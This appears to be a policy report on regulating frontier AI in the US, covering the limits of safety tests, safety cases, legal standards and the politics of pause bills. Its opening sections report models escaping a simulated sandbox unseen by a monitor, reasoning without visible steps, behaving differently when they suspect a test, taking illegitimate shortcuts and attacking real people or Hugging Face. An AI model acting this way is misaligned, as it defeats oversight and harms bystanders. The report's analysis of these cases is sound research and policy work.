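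AISI also tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. Testers use a model's written reasoning to work out why it acted as it did, and they have less to read if the model can solve hard problems without it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while no earlier model had got beyond problems that would take about six minutes.

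In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest version of the environment, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

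*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in anonymized records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The thought that they were being tested appeared in the models' output in 57% to 84% of test runs, but in only 5% to 23% of real uses, Infobae reported. All six behaved worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, although recognizing a test might be expected to improve a model's behavior.

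The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. They respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about doing so, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker, probably because they took the warning itself for a plant. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this by experiment, telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results greatly in opposite directions. The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

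A smaller experiment found the more worrying pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 the chance to take an illegitimate shortcut. It did so in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the situation was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The previous version's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, the two studies together show that officials can't correct for the effect of testing by subtracting a margin from every score, because the error may run in either direction.

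Developers have begun using tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether it recognizes that it is being tested. With this method, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the audit transcripts it examined, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) rightly criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed as a result. A regulator can allow for an error of known size, but without that estimate the 43% figure is hard to use.

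More realistic tests would help, so OpenAI replays anonymized real conversations in simulation. But a model can detect when the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. The company has also found that tests that seem realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, so testers must keep rebuilding them.

### Tests that go out of date

Tests of ability also become outdated. In April 2026 AISI tested an Anthropic model's hacking skills on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that AISI then built a series of harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in.

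AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its cyber range Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, according to RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026). Models solved it the first time the institute used it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

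The result is a limited measure of real danger because the network had automated protection but no human defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI calls the result a floor, because the models could do better with improved software around them, a bigger budget or a human guide.

Bengio and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when many models score near the top. Officials can no longer use Zero Energy to tell which of the two newest models is the better hacker, except by comparing time and cost, and it will be even less useful for judging later models. Designers can build a harder network, but that now takes them longer than some models take to make it obsolete.

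Tests of ability and tests of behavior become unreliable in different ways as they age. Every new model would count as dangerous under an old hacking test, so officials could no longer tell which models were more dangerous than others. New models would probably pass an old behavior test, either because developers have trained them to pass it or because the models have learned to recognize it. An agency that kept using both would have little basis for rejecting models over the hacking test or approving them over the behavior test.

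### What a safety case adds

Each kind of test has its own weakness, so a developer that wants to make a convincing argument has to combine them, and a safety case is a way to do so openly. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other dangerous industries have since adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks.

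Engineers start a safety case by listing the ways in which a system could cause harm. They remove the dangers they can, reduce the others, and record the remaining risk, called residual risk. A nuclear plant, for example, always has some risk of a radioactive leak, however small. In Britain, the plant's operator must make its risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means improving safety until the cost of a further improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

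Feakins and colleagues think this principle can help with the risk of extinction, which overwhelms a comparison of benefits and risks like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Instead of making that comparison, a company would ask whether it had taken every proportionate precaution. That gives the company a workable list of things to do, but an official still couldn't tell from it whether the remaining risk is one in a billion or one in ten.

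Their main criticism is that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Developers mostly argue that a model is safe to release because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker could not rely on test flights alone. It would also have to explain the design decisions that make a crash unlikely. The equivalent for AI might be a record of what the developer left out of the training data to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, how it checked that its training methods did not reward deception, and what it will watch for after release.

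This is good advice for a legislature too, since a rule based only on tests of the finished model would miss most of that record. But the advice has limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing. An AI model's abilities can emerge unpredictably from training, and its risks change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools, so a safety case written in January could be out of date by March. The paper offers standard types of claim and evidence so that developers can update their arguments piece by piece. These would make gaps easier for a reviewer to find, but gaps would remain wherever nobody knows how to get the evidence.

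Producing the document can also become the goal. Safety engineers call it "paper safety" when a company writes its safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases harm developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Both could be right about different companies, and an official reading a polished 300-page argument might struggle to tell whether the company used it to collect evidence or to confirm a decision.

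### The case for refusing anyway

Someone can accept all these limits and still favor an approval requirement. Nearly all the limits apply to tests that find no danger. If a model gives testers accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus, officials don't need three million trials to refuse it. Tests can therefore help officials refuse dangerous models, which is the purpose of an approval requirement, even when the tests can't guarantee that a model is safe.

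A bad result is also hard to dismiss on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even if the model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that evaluators who follow this rule will sometimes judge a model unsafe when it would have behaved well in use, causing a delay while the developer investigates.

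If a developer releases a model after inconclusive safety tests, the public bears the risk without having agreed to it or knowing how large it is. There is a strong argument that the developer should wait instead, because it chose to build the model, knows the most about it and will profit from it. Having to wait would also give the developer a reason to pay for better tests. A company that may release a model after an inconclusive result gains little from a clearer one, which might show that the model is unsafe.

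Developers have sometimes accepted part of this reasoning. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several added extra safeguards when they released models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They treated the lack of evidence as a reason for precautions, but not for withholding the models.

Other industries don't wait for certainty either. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none suffers liver failure, regulators can infer from the 3/*n* rule only that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. They may approve the drug anyway, watch for rarer side effects and withdraw it if they appear. Nuclear regulators license reactors that could leak. On this view, officials should ask AI developers for the best evidence available and compare the remaining risk with a limit they have set in advance.

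The comparison with drugs and nuclear reactors is weaker than it looks, because regulators in those fields have advantages that AI regulators lack. Later patients have roughly the same bodies as those in a drug trial, and their organs don't respond differently because they are being studied, as an AI model may. Evidence about a reactor design can accumulate over decades of service, whereas companies replace AI models within months. Regulators can also recall a drug if they discover a problem, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

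The disagreement is largely about whether waiting would produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. If six more months of testing would settle whether a model can help an amateur make a virus, a delay is easy to justify. But if no known test could settle it, refusing approval until one exists amounts to a ban of unknown length. That may still be the right policy if the risk is terrible enough, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

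How much safety tests can show depends on the danger. Testers can learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability within days by running it on a simulated network, so an agency could reach a defensible decision about many models. The agency could also check a developer's filters by attacking them. But developers currently have no test that would reassure a skeptical official that a model is not hiding its aims, and more trials of the same kind would not change that.

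## How a law can set a safety standard

Tests often can't settle whether a model is safe, so a safety law has to specify who judges the evidence and by what standard. Congress can write a number or a particular test into the statute, state a general standard such as "safe and effective", tell an agency to write the tests, or license private assessors to choose them. Most of the bills combine these methods.

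### Numbers and named tests

If a law sets a numerical limit, a developer can check whether it complies before spending any money. A judge can apply the limit without understanding AI, and a president can't relax it for a friend. A numerical limit can also push an industry to invent something. In 1970 Congress required 1975 cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Carmakers missed the deadline, which Congress extended, but met the standards by the early 1980s, largely with catalytic converters.

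Legal limits on car emissions worked because instruments can measure what comes out of a tailpipe. No instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic, and none of the main bills appears to set a limit on that chance. The numbers in the bills, such as 10^26 computing operations, mostly determine which models and companies they would cover.

Congress could name a test instead, but the effect of a test can change as technology improves. In 1958 Congress barred any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Chemists at the time could detect substances in parts per million. They later learned to detect parts per trillion, so the law came to forbid traces too small to matter. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to let regulators make exceptions for trivial risks. Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban in 1996.

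AI tests go out of date quickly. Models beat the hardest hacking test at the British government's AI Security Institute the first time the institute used it. Changing a statute is slow even when the change is small. For example, S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, would require a joint resolution to change its definition of covered systems. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the president would normally have to sign it.

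### General standards

A general standard can cover a danger nobody has foreseen. But a developer may not learn what the standard requires until an official or a judge applies it, and whoever applies it ends up making the policy.

California's legislature passed a standard of this kind in 2024. SB 1047, from state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. They could not have released a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" about the model's risk, but Wiener accepted "reasonable care" that August after companies objected. The change made compliance depend less on whether the model was safe and more on whether the developer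 had been careful.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected less to its general wording than to the computing-power and cost thresholds that determined which models it covered. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Drafters who choose a general standard still have to decide who must meet it.

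### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

Supporters of an approval requirement often point to industries where companies already need federal approval.

| Product | What Congress wrote | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| New drugs | The maker must submit "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show safety, and "substantial evidence" that the drug works | Which trials are good enough, and when a drug's benefits justify its side effects |
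| Aircraft | The regulator must set minimum standards "required in the interest of safety" and certify designs that meet them | Nearly all technical requirements, including the guideline of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours |
| Nuclear reactors | A plant must give the public "adequate protection" | Detailed design rules, and a goal that accidents add no more than 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death |

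None of these laws sets a numerical limit on risk, so the lack of one in an AI bill is not a decisive objection. In all three fields the applicant has the burden of proof, and an expert agency turns the law's wording into something engineers or doctors can measure. The agency's work can take decades. Congress required "adequate protection" in 1954, and regulators adopted the 0.1% goal in 1986.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes a different idea from each of aviation, drug and nuclear regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design separately from the manufacture of copies. The FDA follows a drug from early research until after it goes on sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor, a license to run it, and features that prevent accidents. An AI regulator could similarly require separate approvals for training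 a model, selling access to it and publishing its weights, as well as measures that keep the model from copying itself out of the developer's systems. Scher works at MIRI, which supports strict limits on AI. MIRI's page for the paper, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

The comparison with drug approval fails because the FDA judges a drug for the use on its label, while a general-purpose model has no single use. Its developer could list intended uses, but the worst dangers come from people who ignore the list or from the model itself.

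Aircraft standards reflect what investigators learned from crashes. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for an equivalent AI disaster may be too late, because people might not recover from losing control of a system more capable than they are. But a regulator that acts before any disaster has to write its standards without the kind of evidence that crash investigations provide.

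The nuclear precedent is weaker politically because licensing reactors did not force any company to stop selling something, whereas AI licensing would interrupt large existing businesses. The United States had no commercial reactors in 1954, and the federal government owned all the fuel until 1964. Copying model weights is also far easier than enriching uranium.

### Leaving the tests to an agency

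An agency can hire specialists and update its tests without a new law, but it works slowly. Mark and Scher describe the usual steps. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex, and the budget office can take another 90 days to review the final version. If both reviews take the full 90 days, the process lasts 210 to 360 days, not counting the time officials spend drafting the rule and answering comments.

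The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for rules on safety frameworks and assessors. The bill requires the ordinary rulemaking procedure, which usually takes longer, so officials could meet the deadline only if reviewers hurried. Congress could waive some of the steps. Courts also let agencies skip public comment for "good cause", as they did for a 2003 rule on revoking the licenses of pilots who posed a security threat.

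An agency may also come to serve the companies it regulates, because its staff depend on them for information and may hope to work for them later. Presidential control can also be a problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies that were out of political favor, and that the danger is greater for a product that can create expressive content. The liberal Center for American Progress also distrusts sole presidential control. It accepts that the executive branch needs the power to restrict models temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

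The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to send a stop order to four congressional committees within three days, but the committees could not cancel it. Giving Congress that power would be difficult, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress would have to pass a new law to override the order, and the president whose administration issued the order could veto that law.

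### The case for and against private assessors

A more detailed statute would leave officials less room to favor anyone, but Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed AI verifiers, thinks this is the wrong remedy. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he said when Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Under Fathom's approach, Congress sets one public standard, competing assessors develop their own methods of testing against it, and the government revokes the license of any assessor whose work fails in practice.

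Licensed assessors would have advantages over an agency. They could pay salaries that the government can't match, and several of them could try different methods at once. They could also drop a useless test without a year of rulemaking, if their licenses allowed it.

Private testing has worked in other fields. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical products for fire hazards in 1894, with money from insurers. The insurers had to pay for fire damage, so they wanted strict tests. Fires were also common enough to expose a careless tester.

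Neither condition holds for frontier AI, because developers would choose and pay their assessors and catastrophes should be rare. Credit ratings are a closer precedent. Banks paid federally recognized agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to thousands that collapsed in the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign agencies to banks, but the final law ordered a study first, and regulators never adopted the system. A similar board for AI assessors would remove their main reason to please developers, but the FRONTIER Act does not include one.

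Revoking licenses for bad results would not solve the problem. Suppose a lenient assessor has five clients, and its leniency leaves each with a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. If the risks are independent, the chance that nothing happens in ten years is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so the lenient assessor would probably have as clean a record as a strict one. Officials would have to check the assessments as well as the results. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an assessor's findings.

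Government oversight of private assessors can also weaken over time. The FAA lets aircraft makers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, House investigators partly blamed this arrangement, and Congress tightened it. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would at least not work for the companies they assess.

Fathom's argument is convincing about test methods, but it does not apply to a limit on risk. If Congress barred any model with more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing 1,000 people, that limit would not go out of date as models improved. Assessors could not currently verify that a model met it, so it would mainly make developers wait when the evidence was inconclusive. Congress can decide whether it wants that without knowing anything about test methods. Fathom itself wants the government to have more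 ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Delegating legislative power

Under current law, a company would have a weak argument that an undefined safety standard unlawfully gives officials the legislative power that the Constitution gives to Congress. Congress has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide officials, and the Supreme Court has not struck down a law for lacking one since 1935. In 2001 the justices upheld clean air standards and rejected the idea that Congress must say exactly how much pollution is too much. In June 2025 they upheld a telephone subsidy program against a similar challenge by six votes to three.

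The Court would almost certainly accept the FRONTIER Act's standard, that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard for approval in the Sanders–Casar bill, S. 5493, is less detailed. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes "clear rules" and a review process to ensure "safe and secure" development, which is hardly vaguer than requiring "adequate protection" from a reactor. The three dissenters in 2025 would have demanded more from Congress, so a future Court might too.

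The 2025 case also concerned a private company that helped run the subsidy program. The Court accepted the company's role because a federal agency kept final authority. It could accept the FRONTIER Act's assessors for the same reason, since they recommend changes and cannot block a release. Giving them a veto would strengthen the bill but invite a more serious challenge, since in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let coal producers set binding wages and hours for their competitors.

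### Interpretation after *Loper Bright*

For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. The ruling rests on a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, so it is not strictly a constitutional limit. A related doctrine requires Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI approval is such a question and conclude that no existing agency has authority to impose it.

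These rulings would matter most to S. 2938 if the Energy Department tried to delay a release on the grounds that the developer had not finished participating in its program. Before 2024, the department could have asked a court to defer to that reading of "participate", which the bill doesn't define. Now it would have to persuade a judge that Congress clearly meant to let it delay a major product, and the bill contains nothing about waiting for results. The department would probably lose, but the developer might first face months of litigation.

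Congress can largely avoid this problem by drafting clearly. It can still expressly give an agency discretion with words such as "appropriate", as the FRONTIER Act does for updates to its rules on safety frameworks. Courts also still defer to agencies on technical facts. In a lawsuit over a final stop order, a judge would probably accept the Secretary's reasonable view of the test results but would decide independently whether a danger from an unreleased model counts as "impending".

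### Vague crimes

Due process requires that people be able to tell what a criminal law forbids. S. 5493 is the most open of the bills to challenge on this ground because it carries prison terms of up to 20 years and its definition of the banned precursor characteristics includes the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence, as quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

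In the closest precedent, *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered any crime presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of the crime and guess how risky it was. A jury deciding whether some ability "could lead to" superintelligence would also have to guess about a technology that nobody has built.

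Courts often read a law narrowly to avoid striking it down, so they might treat the bill's list of six characteristics as complete. The first item, a capacity to "greatly accelerate" AI research, would still be unclear in borderline cases, but the Court said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply such words to real conduct. A company whose model had made research ten times faster would have trouble claiming it didn't know the law applied, while one whose model had made research 30% faster would have a good defense.

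The FRONTIER Act avoids nearly all of this. Its prison terms apply to people who willfully violate a stop order, and each order must identify the developer and the model and describe the restrictions. Sanders and Casar could do the same by making it a crime to keep a model only after their department has notified the company that the model is prohibited.

### Whether a model is speech

The most uncertain challenge would come under the First Amendment. A company could argue that blocking a model's release is a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before it happens. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output is speech.

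Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's training code, because engineers read and discuss it. They doubt that the amendment protects the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that instruct a machine, because nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. Text that a person produces with a model is probably protected as that person's own speech, and readers have a right to receive it.

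There is little case law on whether software and its output count as speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had challenged the licensing of encryption software, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Courts have more often upheld rules on what software does, even when they assumed the code was partly expressive.

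If a court treated release as speech, a licensing system would normally need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Mark and Scher think approval can meet these conditions, but they also describe it as a system in which companies must demonstrate safety, which is hard to reconcile with putting the burden on the government. Putting the burden on the developer is the main feature of an approval requirement, so S. 5493 would be at serious risk. Its sponsors' summaries also include no deadline for decisions.

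The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the Secretary and sets deadlines, but its limits on early court challenges are a weakness. Before a final order, a developer could sue only by claiming that the stop-order section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. A company that accepted the law but believed the Secretary was punishing it for its chatbot's political answers might have to wait up to 45 days before a judge could hear its claim. A court might read the exception broadly to avoid this, but Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence that allows such claims.

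The government would have two good replies. First, the stricter conditions do not apply to a rule that is neutral about content, and a test of whether a model escapes its restrictions has little to do with the ideas it expresses. Second, even a rule that concerns content, such as a test of whether a model explains how to make a virus, could stand if the government showed that it was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban training terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They expect judges to accept the danger of biological weapons more readily than that of loss of control, which some courts might find too abstract. They were writing in September 2025, ten months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that government lawyers could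 cite as a concrete example of loss of control.

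## Who supports and who opposes these bills

Support for regulating frontier AI crosses party lines, but the supporters want different laws, often for incompatible reasons.

### Progressives, safety groups and laboratory staff

Sanders and Casar object to letting a few companies decide how powerful AI should become. In September Sanders told an audience in Washington that the public has had "virtually no input" into the technology. He said society shouldn't let companies keep improving products they admit they are losing control of, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). He also wants the public to share the profits. In June he introduced a bill to create a public wealth fund from a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, the Los Angeles Times reported.

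Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but many Democrats have avoided endorsing the pause. In August reporters asked potential Democratic presidential candidates whether they backed it, and none gave a direct answer, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). Casar tried to make the bill sound less drastic when he introduced it, saying, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). His assurance seems to conflict with the bill's ban on precursor characteristics, which may cover models already on sale.

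Some employees of the leading AI laboratories endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", the Los Angeles Times reported. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

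Far more staff signed a milder petition in July. More than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. They asked for the means to slow down if necessary, which someone who opposes a pause today could also support.

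Safety organizations disagree about how far to go. A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. AVERI, the institute that called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal so far, wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers but would let them keep working in the meantime.

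### Populist conservatives

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, organized the September event, where Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke right after Sanders. "We're not doomers," Bannon said, but he refused to give the companies "carte blanche". He wanted to restrict the exchange of chips, technology and knowledge with China and to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

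Sanders, by contrast, hopes to negotiate a treaty with China. He and Bannon can campaign together against the AI companies, but Bannon's program would probably make the treaty harder to get.

Hawley also distrusts the companies, but he doesn't base his case on the risk of extinction. According to MeriTalk, he said at the September 30 hearing that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. His argument that companies should pay for the damage their products cause could therefore persuade a senator who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense.

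Hawley is just as hostile to the help that some executives want from Congress. He said "no, no, no" to an antitrust exemption, to letting companies write the rules, and to further "colluding". A coordinated slowdown could require agreements between companies that antitrust law forbids, so Hawley might oppose the exemption that would allow them even if he welcomed the slowdown.

### The bipartisan center

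Obernolte and Trahan want outside assessors and an emergency brake, but not a general requirement for federal approval. They still want the duties to be compulsory. Trahan told CNN that their FRONTIER Act "doesn't work on the voluntary system", according to Scripps News.

In November, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans to help write bills and to quickly investigate AI malfunctions, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. It could give Congress expertise that most members lack. But it started with just over two dozen of the House's 435 members, and they can join without endorsing any particular bill.

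### Opponents

Libertarian writers worry most about lost benefits. An April article in Reason argued that fewer people would try to advance AI if the government could seize a product for being too good. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't give the government that power, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. Investors will put less money into a new model if officials might keep it off the market, and some of the models they don't fund would have been useful.

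The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has urged lawmakers to regulate AI by sector instead of as a technology, with the FDA overseeing medical AI and bank regulators overseeing AI that approves loans. This makes sense for specialized products, but it doesn't settle who should oversee a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, as was the case with the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

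Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, has said that he supports guardrails but that companies, not Congress, should police safety. The investors who finance Leading the Future, the main industry-backed political network, do want a federal law. The network wants one set of light rules in place of different rules in each state. Zac Moffatt, a strategist for the network, spoke of "the need for a national regulatory framework" in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

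### The calls for a slowdown

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He said that "neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Several researchers publicly agreed with his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low.

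Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also worried him, because a more capable group of agents with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

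Amodei thought the pause others proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He argued that an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

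His plan has three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

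Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training, so his plan is much milder than the Sanders–Casar pause.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk all expressed agreement with Amodei, WLRN reported. Altman said OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would be a different policy from Amodei's, because holding back a release does nothing about a dangerous prototype inside the company, such as the one behind the July attack.

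Altman and Amodei went further before the United Nations Security Council on September 23. Altman said that no one should accept even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each technology it releases "is actually safe". The researcher Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the excuse that competition leaves companies no choice.

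### What the companies have asked for

Taken literally, Amodei's promise means that Anthropic should keep a model off the market until it knows the model is safe. The company's draft bill would instead let a model stay on sale unless the government convinced a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A company can hold itself to a stricter standard than it wants the law to impose, especially if it fears a hostile administration. But the promise doesn't restrain less careful competitors, and Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

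He does want governments to require other frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators. That would give officials better information about models still in training, but it would not give anyone the power to block a release.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown negotiated among the leading companies could protect their positions. It could also cost Anthropic the most, since it had the most sales to lose. The company's interest therefore doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, but it is a good reason to have someone else set the pace of AI development.

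OpenAI's position is less clear. Altman proposed licensing to Congress in 2023 and supported a slower pace in 2026. Meanwhile the company's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to finance Leading the Future, a network that tried to defeat one of the country's best-known sponsors of AI safety law. His donations were personal and not part of OpenAI's lobbying.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025 from donors including Brockman and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Its main rival, Public First, supports more government oversight. Public First's political committee raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*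 (2026).

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Federal filings up to October 20 show lower spending on particular races. Leading the Future's network spent about $34 million and groups that want stronger safeguards spent $39 million, based on figures in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Both sides put most of that money into primaries, where a few million dollars can make an unknown candidate familiar.

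Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him, but he lost the June primary by 39% to 35%. Despite this support, he criticized Anthropic's draft bill in October.

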